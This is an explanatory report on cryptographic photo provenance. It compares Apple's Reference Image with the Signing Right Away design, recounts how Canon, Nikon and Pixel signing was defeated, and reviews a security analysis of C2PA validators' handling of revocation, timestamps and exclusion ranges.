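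Signing *R* inside the sensor prevents the swap, but someone then has to confirm that *P* came from *R* through honest processing. The camera could publish *R* and let viewers do the processing. That would be bad for privacy, because *R* may show more of the scene than the photographer wanted to publish, and signatures from one sensor's key would link all the pictures it took. The processing can instead run in a protected part of the phone or on a server that viewers trust. Apple Reference Image, launched in September 2026, uses a server. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025), an earlier proposal, keeps the processing on the phone.

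### Why Microsoft wants secure enclaves in cameras

In their January 2026 report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support "high-confidence" results, meaning that a checker can verify a file's stated origin and edits with certainty under defined conditions. They conclude that cameras need secure enclaves to support such results.

Their reasons are based on who controls the equipment. A company that generates images on its own servers can keep users away from the signing key, the program that writes the manifest and the connection between them. An offline camera contains all three, and its owner may be the forger. The owner could try to extract the key, or alter the program so that it writes false statements and still gets a valid signature.

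An enclave can hold the key and run the program that writes the manifest, but it doesn't protect its inputs. The enclaves that Young and colleagues call for are therefore a minimum, and sensor signing is one way to protect the pixels on their way to the enclave. The finding applies less clearly to expensive news cameras, which Young and colleagues note may already contain secure chips.

Requiring a connection would not solve the problem because, as Young and colleagues point out, secure online services will be neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations. They want secure offline signing to become widely available. Until it does, they recommend certificates that reflect how secure the device was, and checking tools that discourage people from relying too much on a weakly protected signature.

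### How the iPhone makes a signed negative

Apple divides the work into making a "secure digital negative" on the phone and developing it later. When the photographer turns on Reference mode, the main camera's sensor restarts through a secure boot, which lets it run only approved code. The sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and in this mode its own firmware can't modify the data. Someone who has taken over the operating system could still delete the picture, but any change to the pixels would invalidate the signature.

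The sensor also signs the metadata it produces. The secure enclave signs metadata that comes from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length and the boundaries of the digital zoom. If those values were wrong, they could crop the picture or misdescribe the lens, but they couldn't add anything to the scene, because Apple keeps them separate from the pixels.

Apple doesn't trust the phone's clock for the time of capture, so the phone requests a signed token from Apple's time service every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The negative includes this token, so the phone can't have completed it before the service issued the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second token, which sets the latest possible time.

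Suppose the phone receives one token at 14:00, takes a picture at 14:09 and receives a second token at 14:10. The negative shows that the picture was taken between 14:00 and 14:10. Without a connection, the range is wider. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the phone can add the second token later. A photographer who loses signal at 9:00 and regains it at 18:00 can prove only that a picture dates from those nine hours. The Pixel 10's internal clock gives a more exact time offline, but viewers have to trust the phone that took the picture.

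### From the negative to a picture

The negative stays on the phone until the photographer chooses to develop it. The phone then uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple built to process personal data for its AI features without Apple being able to see the data.

The servers check the signatures of the sensor and the enclave, as TechSpot explains. They also check that approved software handled the image and that the two components belong to the same iPhone, so nobody can pair a sensor from one phone with an enclave from another. If all the checks pass, the servers fill in the missing colours, adjust the tones and compress the result into a JPEG. Apple lets outside experts examine the software that does this, so they can check that *f* does what Apple says it does.

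Apple's signing service then signs the JPEG. It combines an RSA signature with one from ML-DSA-87, a newer method designed to withstand quantum computers, because a photograph may need to stay verifiable for decades. The finished picture has Apple's signature instead of the sensor's, so an outsider can't use the signature to tell which pictures came from the same phone.

The reference image is meant to be compared with the ordinary photograph. Apple's launch announcement (2026) shows the two side by side in its Photos app, and other apps can display the reference image too. A newspaper can then publish a cropped or brightened version and let readers compare it with the reference image. Readers don't have to trust the editing software, as they do with a cropped photo under C2PA. But they make the comparison by eye, and could easily miss a small change in a crowded scene.

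### Revocation without a name

Apple plans for some fraudulent images to get through. The cloud servers give each reference image a confidence score, based on whether it has the characteristics expected of Apple's camera hardware. The score could expose false data signed with a stolen sensor key. Apple can revoke one picture, or every picture from a given sensor, without needing to see the pictures.

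To revoke all of a sensor's pictures, Apple has to know which pictures the sensor took. According to the passage Schneier (2026) quotes in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, the revocation service links each photo's identifier to its sensor in a record the public can't see. The service has no access to the images themselves. Viewers' devices check a picture against a list they already hold, so the check doesn't reveal which picture someone is looking at.

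Google made the opposite choice for the Pixel 10 and says it cannot connect the phone's certificates to a user. Apple's record makes revocation easier but weakens anonymity. The public cannot use it to link two pictures, but Apple can, and a court could order Apple to disclose the link. Whether Apple could also name the photographer depends on what other records it holds about the phone.

Revocation could also link pictures to each other, since an observer who sees ten become invalid in the same update may guess that they came from one phone. Apple says that revoking a device's images does not show which ones share a sensor, and it could support this by revoking pictures from many sensors together.

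A reader of Schneier's blog warns of a different danger, that someone could deliberately compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple invalidates all the evidence on it. Being able to revoke a whole sensor does create this risk. The time bounds could limit the damage if Apple could find out when the compromise happened and revoked only pictures taken after it.

### Keeping the work inside the phone

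Signing Right Away addresses the same concern as Apple's design, but it still relies mostly on the phone's processor being trustworthy. When the camera starts, the sensor and processor prove their identities to each other, which should exclude any device that imitates a sensor. The sensor then encrypts each frame and attaches a message authentication code, a short tag computed with a secret key the two chips share. If anyone alters the frame in transit, the tag no longer matches when the processor checks it. Frames also have sequence numbers, so an attacker can't record a frame and insert it again later.

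Only the processor can check these tags, because only the two chips have the secret key. A protected area of the processor therefore decrypts the frame, turns it into a picture and signs a C2PA manifest with the phone's own key, so the operating system never handles an unsigned picture.

| | Apple Reference Image | Signing Right Away |
|---|---|---|
| At the sensor | Signs the pixels | Encrypts each frame and adds a tag |
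| Where processing happens | Apple's cloud | Protected area of the phone's processor |
| Final signature | Apple's signing service | The phone's own key |
| Format | Apple's own | C2PA |
| Capture time | Range set by Apple's time service | Protected clock in the phone |
| Video | No | Included in the design |
| Status | In phones since September 2026 | Partial prototype, described in October 2025 |

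Jang's design has clear advantages, since it needs no upload and any C2PA validator can read the result. However, a successful attack on the protected area of a phone would let the attacker sign false pictures, whereas Apple does the final processing out of the phone owner's reach. Jang's manifests also contain a statement signed with the device's unique key, so pictures from one phone would be easy to link. Jang presents this as an advantage for photographers who want to prove authorship, but the same default can't also serve whistleblowers, who need their pictures to be hard to link.

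Very little of the system has been built. The prototype, based on a 2024 design, connected a small camera to a programmable chip, which computed the tags and passed them to a hobbyist computer. Jang lists the encrypted link, the C2PA signature, the protected processing area and the move to commercial phones as later stages.

The main measurement concerns speed. The chip took about ten million clock cycles to compute the tag for one frame of 1920 × 1232 pixels, or roughly four cycles per pixel. Video at 30 frames per second would therefore need

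10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles per second,

a clock speed of at least 300 MHz, which was more than the design could practically reach on that chip. Jang concludes that such systems need dedicated cryptographic hardware. That is probably right for phones, but the test covered one module on one chip, so it doesn't prove that every programmable chip would be too slow. Still photographs are much less demanding. At 100 MHz, the same module would take a tenth of a second per picture.

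Jang rates the architecture's resistance to tampering as "very high", but the prototype tested whether the tags could be computed and delivered, not whether an attacker could defeat them. There is better evidence that parts of the idea are practical. Jang reports that the photo verification company Truepic had already built a similar system on phones with Qualcomm chips, using the chips' protected processing area and secure image hardware.

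### A real sensor can photograph a screen

Either system, working as designed, would sign a photograph of a screen, because a sensor responds to light from a display in the same way as light from a street. The "unbreakable link to reality" that Jang writes of goes back only as far as the light entering the lens.

Apple's other protections do little to detect a photograph of a screen. The confidence score, as TechSpot describes it, tests for the characteristics of Apple's camera hardware, which such a photograph has because a real iPhone took it. The timestamps show when the phone took the picture, not when the event happened. Apple's servers could search the raw data for moiré patterns and reflections, which should be easier to find there than in a compressed JPEG, but the search could only estimate the probability that the picture shows a screen.

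Sensor signing still makes forgery harder. A forger who displays fakes on a screen has to photograph each one with an eligible phone, and each attempt may leave traces or lead Apple to revoke the sensor's pictures. This hinders bulk fraud more than political deception, which may need only one convincing picture.

Sony's depth check is one answer to this objection. The photographer uploads the picture to Sony and receives a shareable report that can state that the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject.

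A check of this kind is likely to work best at close range. One common way to measure depth compares the view from two points, between which a nearby object appears to shift more than a distant one:

shift on the sensor = focal length × distance between the viewpoints ÷ distance to the object.

With a 50 mm lens and viewpoints 20 mm apart, the image of a person 2 metres away shifts by 0.5 mm on the sensor, and that of a person 2.5 metres away shifts by 0.4 mm. If each pixel is 0.004 mm wide, the difference is 25 pixels, which is easy to measure. For buildings 200 and 250 metres away, the difference is a quarter of a pixel. Sony may use another technique, but a distant skyline is hard to tell from a flat picture of one by depth alone.

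Some genuine photographs also show flat things, such as a leaked document or a mural, so a missing depth result can't count as evidence of forgery. To judge the depth check, a picture editor would need to know how often it accepts a photographed screen and how often it rejects a real scene, preferably from tests by a laboratory independent of Sony.

### Depending on Apple's cloud

A photographer can take a reference picture anywhere, but nobody else can check it until the phone has connected to Apple's servers. This is awkward in places where proof matters most, such as a city whose government has cut off the internet.

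Sending the undeveloped file to an editor is a poor substitute. A reader of Schneier's blog quotes Apple's warning that such a file may include the phone's serial number, and the full frame even if the photographer zoomed in. The file could identify the phone and show bystanders the photographer had left out. A photographer who doesn't know this could lose the anonymity the system was built to protect.

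InfoQ reported developers' objections that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. To limit this risk, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that Apple's staff have no special access that would let them bypass the privacy protections, even in an emergency, and that an attacker be unable to target one user without attempting to break into the whole system. Apple (2026) has also published an outside auditor's report on its claim that its controls over the provisioning of the system were effective from May 2025 to April 2026, a period that ended before Reference Image launched.

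The servers can still have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced in July that a researcher had earned $150,000 for finding a vulnerability in Private Cloud Compute. There is no evidence that it affected Reference Image, which did not yet exist as a product, and paying outsiders to look for flaws is good practice. But the case shows why it matters that experts actually inspect the software rather than just being allowed to.

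Even if the servers are secure, viewers have to rely on Apple for nearly everything else. Apple designed the sensor and the enclave, and it runs the time service, the signing service and the revocation list. Another reader of Schneier's blog asks why Apple didn't use C2PA, which would have made the pictures compatible with other companies' tools. Apple could have added a C2PA manifest to the JPEG while keeping its sensor and cloud processing. Viewers who doubt Apple would then at least have a familiar format and could ask for a timestamp from an outside authority.

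### Could signed capture protect a live face check?

Sensor signing would help most against live face swaps, which random challenges do little to stop. The software swaps the face after the sensor has recorded the scene. If the bank received pixels signed by the sensor, it would see the impostor's own face, which wouldn't match the document. Attackers would have to go back to masks and screens, which liveness checks detect better.

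Reference Image can't yet do this. It works only with the main camera on the back of the phone, while people normally take selfies with the front one. It signs still photographs, but many liveness checks need movement. The picture also has to pass through Apple's cloud before the bank can check it. Apple's announcement describes ways for other apps to display reference images, but not a way for a bank's app to require one during a session.

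The signature would also have to be fresh. Apple's time bounds would rule out a picture from last month, but on a connected phone they leave a range of several minutes. They also don't tie the picture to one application, so a genuine picture taken for one session might pass in another. To prevent this, the sensor or the enclave would have to sign a challenge from the bank together with the pixels, as in device attestation.

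Signing Right Away comes closer, because it covers video and rejects repeated frames. But its sequence numbers protect only the link between the sensor and the processor, so the bank would still need its own challenge. A ten-second check at 30 frames per second also has 300 frames, which would take the prototype's chip three billion clock cycles to process.

A bank may not need a signed file if the phone's hardware can confirm, in reply to the bank's challenge, that the app received its video from the built-in sensor. Part of this already exists for cars. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the usual camera link in phones, has published a security framework that lets a car's computer authenticate its cameras and detect altered frames. As Jang notes, that protection ends at the processor, which has no standard way to prove the result to anyone else. Android's attestation statement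 has no field for that result. Even if it did, phone makers would have to protect the rest of the path to the app, since an attacker who controls the operating system could replace the frames after the processor had checked them.

Banks and photographers also want different things from the signature. Apple hides which pictures came from the same phone, but a bank would want to know if one phone had supplied the faces of fifty applicants. A version for identity checks would have to reveal that link to the bank while hiding it from everyone else.

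The photo of the identity document is a more promising place to start because it is a still picture, usually taken with the main camera. A signature from the sensor would make it much harder to inject an edited image of a passport, but an attacker could still photograph a forged passport.

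## How have signing cameras been made to certify false images?

Canon and Nikon sold ways to authenticate photographs years before C2PA existed, and researchers extracted the secret keys from cameras and used them to make false images pass both systems' checks. Forgeries of Nikon and Google signatures in 2025 and 2026 didn't require a stolen key, because the devices signed the false images themselves.

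### The keys in Canon's and Nikon's older cameras

Canon's Original Data Security system added verification data to each picture. Anyone with Canon's checking kit could use this data to check for changes to the image, its date or its GPS position. The Associated Press used the system, and Canon promoted it for legal evidence. For one model, the EOS-1D Mark III, it also had a security certification from IPA (2007), a Japanese government agency.

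In November 2010, ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that sells forensic and password-recovery software, announced that it had extracted keys from Canon cameras and used them to authenticate fake images (*Canon Original Data Security System Compromised*, 2010). Canon's own software accepted one of the sample pictures, which showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the Moon, as an original.

Computerworld reported the cause from a presentation by ElcomSoft's analyst Dmitry Sklyarov. Canon called its verification data a signature, but the system used an HMAC, a kind of message authentication code. From a secret key *k* and a picture *m*, the camera computes a tag

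*t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*).

To check the picture, someone computes the tag again with the same *k* and compares the two tags. Anyone who can extract *k* from the device that makes the tag or the one that checks it can forge tags. C2PA avoids this weakness by using key pairs, in which the public key can check signatures but can't make them.

The second version of Canon's system used a 256-bit key, which is too long to guess. But all cameras of the same model had the same key, and it was not stored in a chip that could protect it from the camera's owner. Extracting the key from one camera was therefore enough to forge pictures from any camera of that model. Sklyarov extracted keys for ten models and also broke the third version of the system.

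ElcomSoft said Canon couldn't fix the flaw. That is plausible for cameras already sold, because a software update could replace the key but not add a chip to protect the new one. For future models, Sklyarov advised Canon to compute the tag in a processor that never reveals the key, and to stop its cameras from running other people's software.

Five months later, ElcomSoft (2011) announced that it had done the same to Nikon's Image Authentication System. It blamed how the cameras handled the signing key and listed nine affected models, which it said were all the current models with the feature. The announcement left out the technical details, so readers could not tell whether Nikon's cameras also shared a key.

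ElcomSoft had a commercial interest in publicity and overstated its case when it called Canon's entire system useless. The certified EOS-1D Mark III, for instance, is not among the ten models that Computerworld lists. But ElcomSoft published its forged pictures, so anyone with the makers' software could test its central claim. Canon acknowledged the report after several attempts to reach it, while Nikon, according to ElcomSoft, never replied.

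The discovery also cast doubt on genuine pictures. ElcomSoft's chief executive, Vladimir Katalov, asked how anyone could know "that others haven't been doing this for years". Canon's software couldn't detect such forgeries, because a tag computed with an extracted key is identical to one from the camera. Computerworld pointed out that defence lawyers might use the flaws to challenge photographic evidence. Britain's Crown Prosecution Service said that if they did, the court would hear legal argument and decide.

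Canon has since built a new system on C2PA. Canon (2026) announced in May that it would offer the system to news organisations for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues certificates and applies trusted timestamps. Certificates let a manufacturer give each camera its own key and revoke a single key without abandoning a whole model, but they don't protect the key inside the camera.

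### The Nikon Z6III and the picture it did not take

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, in a software update that also launched the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators "who require a high level of trustworthiness in their work". The service was officially in beta but open to the public.

Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it. The camera's multiple-exposure function blends several pictures into one and can use a stored picture as one of them, but it did not check where the stored picture came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how Horshack got the camera to sign an image that showed only the words "Hacked by Horshack!", which came from another Z6III on which C2PA was not active. The Content Authenticity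 Initiative's online checker accepted the signed image.

All the cryptography worked correctly. The key was secret, the certificate was genuine and the hash matched the file. The error was in what the signature implied, namely that this camera had captured this picture. When a camera turns a raw image *R* from its own sensor into a picture *P*, it knows the origin of everything in *P*. A multiple exposure combines two or more raw images,

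*P* = *f*(*R*₁, *R*₂),

and the Z6III signed *P* as its own even when it had recorded only *R*₁. A camera can vouch for a blended picture only if it can vouch for every part.

The mistake is easy to make, because multiple exposure is much older than C2PA and cameras had never needed to check where the pictures it used came from. PetaPixel suggests that the camera should reject unsigned pictures as inputs. Horshack also proposed that the camera should not sign multiple exposures at all, which would be little inconvenience to news photographers. Under C2PA, the camera could instead record the stored picture as an ingredient of unknown origin. Horshack calls functions that can use a stored file "soft targets", and a maker has to apply its chosen solution to all of them.

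Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces the notice, in which Nikon promised an update once it had corrected the fault. Over the next few weeks, Horshack also got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed image was an exact digital copy, so it had none of the traces that a photograph of a screen might have.

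The suspension had stopped new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. In late September, Nikon therefore told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Horshack thought the company had done everything it could, although some checking tools ignored the revocation and still accepted the pictures.

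Revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon told them in its email that the credentials on their existing pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". After a key theft, trusted timestamps can show which pictures were signed before the theft, so their credentials can still be trusted. Timestamps couldn't help here because the flaw had been in the camera since the first day of the service. The loss was small because Nikon suspended the service about a week after launch. If Horshack had found the flaw three years later, a news agency could have lost the credentials on three years of photographs.

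Nikon promised to announce on its cloud website when the service would return, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* (2025) adds that a final fix would probably need another software update and that Nikon had given no timetable. The latest press reports still describe the service as suspended, and none gives terms for its return. PetaPixel suggested blocking signing on cameras that don't have the corrected software, which would be sensible because an owner who wants to forge pictures has no reason to install it.

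Nikon has also been developing a watermark with the news agency Agence France-Presse, to keep a picture's origin verifiable after someone has removed its metadata. The watermark would not have corrected the Z6III's flaw, because if the camera's software treats a picture from another source as its own, it will probably watermark that picture too.

### The Pixel forgeries of August 2026

In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published AI-made media that passed C2PA validation as if captured by a Pixel phone's camera. The forgeries required control of the phone's operating system but did not break the cryptography.

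Google's engineers had included a caveat about this kind of failure, which an attestation check can miss because it mainly covers how the phone started. But the Pixel's camera app had assurance level 2, C2PA's highest. Lynch and Hanna had presented this as an advantage of Android, then the only platform on which a mobile app could reach that level. The forgeries show that a viewer can't treat level 2 as proof of capture, though they don't show that C2PA was wrong to award it.

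Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have responded publicly. About a week later, Google extended Content Credentials to its Messages app, a launch it had probably planned long before. Android Authority's *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (2026) says that the credentials show a file's history, not whether the picture is real. In a forgery like Buchanan's, however, the history is also false.

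Google's warnings to viewers are narrower than its engineers' caveat. Some YouTube videos have the label "Captured with a camera". A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News quotes YouTube's help page, where Google admits that someone could film a screen and says that camera makers will continue to develop ways to detect this. The commenter complains that the page mentions none of the other known limitations. The complaint is fair, because a viewer who knows only about screens might trust a picture that shows no sign of one.

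### Which part failed

| Case | What failed | What the forger needed | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon, 2010 | Storage of a secret key shared by all cameras of a model | The key | New hardware that protects the key |
| Nikon, 2011 | Handling of the signing key | The key | Better protection of the key |
| Nikon Z6III, 2025 | A camera function that did not check its input | A camera with a certificate | Corrected software and new certificates |
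| Pixel, 2026 | The running operating system | Control of a phone that can sign | A patch for the flaw used, and protection that starts closer to the sensor |

The change from stolen keys to misused devices is progress. A stolen shared key works on any computer, and revoking it affects every honest camera of that model. Someone who misuses a device has to keep using that device to sign false images. If the maker can identify it, the maker can correct the device's software or refuse it new certificates.

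Secure chips solve the problem that Sklyarov found, but not the later ones, in which false input was signed with a key that was still safe. Apple's Reference Image addresses both of these, because neither a stored file from another camera nor frames substituted by the operating system would have a valid signature from the phone's sensor.

The cases also show that a certificate for one component says little about the security of the whole camera. The Pixel 10's security chip has the top grade for resistance to attack, and nothing in the forgeries suggests that the grade was undeserved, because the attack was not on the chip. Likewise, the Z6III's key storage could have passed any test without anyone examining the multiple-exposure function. An evaluator therefore needs to examine every way a picture can reach the signing step. C2PA's conformance programme relies on documents from the maker,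 and a maker that has overlooked a function is unlikely to describe its risks.

Dedicated cameras may have more of these weaknesses than phones. An anonymous Hacker News commenter expects them to do "considerably worse" than the Pixel, because people have run their own software on many camera models. The commenter tested nothing, but the argument matches Sklyarov's second recommendation to Canon.

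### How much a rare forgery matters

After the Pixel forgeries, some commenters on Hacker News defended signed photographs, arguing that hardly anyone would take over a phone's operating system to fake a picture. One guessed that C2PA would stop 99.9% of malicious users, many of whom don't even remove the visible watermarks from AI images. The same commenter argued that locks are useful even though burglars can pick them.

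This defence is much stronger for the Pixel than for the Z6III. heise online calls Horshack's original method simple, and it took little more skill than operating the camera. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in October 2026, by contrast, participants earned $560,000 for attacks on the Pixel 10 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). That sum is only a rough guide to the cost of a forged photograph, because it covers several attacks that may not be suited to forging photographs, and a forger who owns the phone doesn't have to break into it remotely.

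Even if the cost were that high, it would deter someone who wants to fake damage for an insurance claim, but not a government or a criminal group that expects to make millions. Such attackers sometimes know of flaws before the manufacturer fixes them. In September 2026, Google fixed a flaw in Pixel phones that attackers had already used against a few chosen targets (WinFuture's *Zero-Day wird ausgenutzt* (2026)). Nothing connects those attacks with photo signing, but they show that some people have the means to compromise a Pixel.

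The number of people with the necessary skill also matters less if they can work for others. A commenter points out that one person with a compromised phone could sign pictures for any number of customers. The trade in injection tools developed in a similar way, and fraudsters can now buy tools they couldn't build themselves.

Critics add that a system that stops almost all forgers makes the remaining ones more dangerous, because viewers learn to trust signed pictures. Whether that outweighs the benefit depends on how much trust rises and how much harm the remaining forgeries do. Suppose 1,000 people each publish one fake, and viewers believe 30% of the fakes. Now suppose viewers start to demand signatures and only one forger obtains one. If viewers disbelieve the 999 unsigned fakes and have a 90% chance of believing the signed one, the expected number of successful deceptions falls from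 300 to 0.9.

If all fakes are equally harmful, the defenders are right. But if the skilled forger's picture would do *h* times as much harm as an ordinary fake, the expected harm is 299.7 + 0.3*h* without signatures and 0.9*h* with them. Signatures therefore increase the expected harm when *h* is more than about 500. A fake that moves a stock market or starts a riot could easily do more than 500 times as much harm as a false insurance claim. If signatures didn't make viewers more trusting, however, they would reduce harm whatever the value of *h*, so designers have good reason to avoid badges that imply more than a signature can prove.

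The example assumes that viewers disbelieve unsigned pictures, which favours the defenders. As long as most genuine photographs are also unsigned, a casual forger loses very little by posting an unsigned fake, but a skilled forger can benefit from a signed one as soon as some viewers trust the badge.

None of the reports on these cases describes a victim. The published forgeries were demonstrations, and several were deliberately absurd. The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that nobody has used the same flaws to deceive people, because a successful forgery would look like a genuine photograph and its maker would have no reason to announce it.

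One defender expects that a court, at least, will know that signatures are fallible. The Crown Prosecution Service's answer about Canon gives this some support, but the court would look into the matter only if the defence raised it. Defence lawyers can do so after researchers publish a flaw, but they are much less likely to challenge a signed photograph when only the forger knows of the weakness.

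Signatures are more useful when the person relying on a picture has some other recourse against the person who supplied it. A commenter from an advertising agency says the agency collects C2PA records from its suppliers so that it can recover its money if one of them passes off AI work as their own. The agency knows who the supplier is and has a contract with them, and a forged record would be further evidence of fraud. Someone relying on an anonymous photograph of a massacre has no such recourse, and a well-funded forger has far more reason to fake that photograph than an advertising image.

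## Can the person who checks a signed file rely on the answer?

A picture editor who receives a signed photograph uploads it to a validator, often a free website, which does the cryptographic calculations and shows her the result. The result can mislead her even if the camera worked properly and nobody stole its key, because the validator may skip a check or display details that the signature doesn't protect.

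An outside team examined this step in the paper *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Enis Golaszewski and eight colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, wrote it with Neal Krawetz, who develops software for examining photographs, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. They posted it in April 2026 and revised it in June. They call it the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA.

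### Five security goals

The team studied version 2.2 of C2PA's specification, version 0.1 of its conformance programme, and a selection of validators. Its published examples come from the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify, Adobe's Content Authenticity Inspect, Verifieddit and Proofmode Verify.

The researchers also built a formal model, a mathematical description of the messages between the signing camera, the time-stamping authority and the validator. Software can search such a model for ways an attacker could leave two participants with different information without breaking any cryptography. The model showed that the camera and the validator agree on the assertions in a claim, but not necessarily on its timestamp.

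The researchers judged C2PA against five goals. C2PA promises only two of them, and the researchers added the other three because they think any such system needs to meet them.

| Goal | What validators should do | Does C2PA promise it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Detect changes to the credentials | Yes | They may accept compromised keys |
| Weak file integrity | Detect changes outside the exclusion ranges | Yes | They may accept compromised keys |
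| Timestamp agreement | Have the same timestamp as the camera | No | Someone can replace the timestamp |
| Validator consistency | Agree with each other, given the same version and trust lists | No | Optional checks and loose rules |
| Strong file integrity | Detect any change to the file | No | Exclusion ranges |

The April summary concludes that C2PA achieves none of these goals. For the two that C2PA promises, this conclusion holds only if an attacker has a compromised key. In the abstract of a February talk, Golaszewski and colleagues wrote that C2PA achieves "its limited goal that assertions of provenance are tamper-evident", which fits the result of their formal model. Someone without a trusted key still can't alter a signed claim unnoticed. The harsher April conclusion makes sense for a system that courts might rely on, but it could leave a newspaper reader thinking that the signatures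 don't work at all.

### A revoked certificate can still pass

C2PA recommends that a camera check its certificate's status with the certificate authority just before signing, and store the authority's signed reply in the manifest. A validator can then read the reply without contacting anyone. But that reply can't reflect a problem discovered after signing. To learn about such a problem, the validator has to query the authority, which C2PA makes optional to protect the user's privacy. A validator that skips the query records the omission as information, not as a failure.

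Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture. According to the team, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, so an editor who tried both would have had no explanation to help her tell which answer was right.

Nikon couldn't fix this alone. In 2025, heise online's *Photo news* column said that C2PA probably had no plan for a global recall of such certificates, and called for validators everywhere to stop accepting photographs made with the faulty software. It also suggested that C2PA's members test one another's camera updates before release.

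Golaszewski and colleagues want strict revocation checks and think these can be compatible with users' privacy. An authority can publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked. As with Apple's Reference Image, a validator that holds the whole list doesn't reveal which photograph its user is looking at. C2PA's specification forbids signing products from using such lists, because downloading one for every authority could take a long time and the lists may be too big to store in a manifest.

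That objection has some merit for the Pixel 10, which uses a new certificate for every picture. Revoking all the certificates of a phone that had signed 10,000 pictures would add 10,000 entries to the list, compared with one entry for a camera that has a single certificate.

### Dates and places that the signature doesn't protect

A trusted timestamp covers the signature, but the signature doesn't cover the timestamp. With *C* as the claim and *H* as the hash function, the camera computes *s* and then the time-stamping authority computes *t*:

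*s* = Sign(*C*)

*t* = Sign_TSA(*H*(*s*), time).

*C* is complete before *t* exists, so *C* can't refer to *t*. A second timestamp for the same signature is as valid as the original, and the validator can't detect a swap. The team changed the date of a test image this way, and Verify displayed the new date with no indication that it might not be the original.

Replacing the timestamp can only make a picture look newer, because an honest authority signs the current time. A photograph of a June flood could appear to date from September if the camera's certificate was still valid then. The team proposes putting signed evidence of the time among the assertions, so that the camera's signature covers it. Apple similarly includes a time token in the iPhone's secure digital negative.

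The opposite error is possible too. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, October 2026) presented a signed image that showed the winning numbers of a EuroMillions draw, with a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. The time-stamping authority had worked correctly. The image could show the numbers because the contents of C2PA's exclusion ranges can be changed after signing. Buchanan, who also made the Pixel forgeries, points out that the picture is visibly edited and isn't an attempt at lottery fraud.

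Exclusion ranges also affect location. The Pixel 10 Pro placed a photo's GPS position in one. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a photo from this model, and Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change. They suggest additional signatures for details that a photographer may want to remove. If the location had its own signature, a photographer could delete both, but nobody could substitute a different place.

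These flaws matter even though they leave most of the pixels protected, because many misleading photographs are real pictures with a false date or place. Young and colleagues warn that someone could cause alarm by presenting a past catastrophe as a current one. A valid signature would make such a claim more convincing if viewers assumed that the signature covered everything on the screen.

### Why two validators disagree

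Some disagreement between validators follows from C2PA's own rules. A validator has to support only one version of the specification. It may treat anything from a version it doesn't support as absent and process the rest. Validators can also differ in their trust lists and revocation checks.

The team found that users could get conflicting answers about whether AI had generated an image, as well as about whether its signature was valid. An ignored AI declaration could cause the first kind of conflict, since a viewer who doesn't see it may assume there is none.

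C2PA certifies validators through its conformance programme, but the team says the programme sets no security requirements for them. Young and colleagues, whose employer, Microsoft, co-founded C2PA, describe the programme as a transparent assurance process. The Nikon example shows that an editor can't use certification to decide which validator to believe.

Mistakes in individual programs add to the confusion. In November 2026, *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (TheDropTimes, 2026) reported that the developers of an add-on for Drupal, a system for running websites, had corrected several errors that could lead to a wrong verdict, though important limitations remained. Errors are unsurprising in an early test version, but a reader who sees the add-on's verdict on a news site may not know that it is still being tested.

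### When an honest file stops validating

A validator can also reject a file that nobody has altered. The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image in a pilot project, and validators accepted it in January 2025. A year later, Verify and Adobe's Inspect rejected the same file because its credentials had expired.

C2PA's specification gives an example of a camera photo whose manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". Under its detailed rules, this is true only if the manifest has a usable trusted timestamp.

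This is a serious problem for archives. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and the team cites periods of 25 months for some financial records and two years for political advertisements. An office that signs its files therefore needs to check that each one has a timestamp, and it probably also needs to keep its own record of successful checks. Otherwise, a future researcher may get the same "invalid" result for an authentic election notice as for a forged one.

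### What C2PA has changed

C2PA and Google adopted some of the team's suggestions. The team had criticised the lack of version information in claims. Version 2.3 lets signing products add this information and record which trust list they used to check the earlier pictures in an edited file, though both are optional.

Google also changed the Pixel 10. According to the February abstract, the phone's first version left important metadata out of its signed claims. The April summary reports some improvements in the Pixel 10 Pro, but the false GPS position in the same summary shows that part of the problem remained.

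Version 2.3, however, extended exclusion ranges to another method of hashing files, to "support more flexible hashing scenarios". Version 2.4, which C2PA released in April 2026, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns and kept the exclusion ranges that Buchanan's lottery image relied on.

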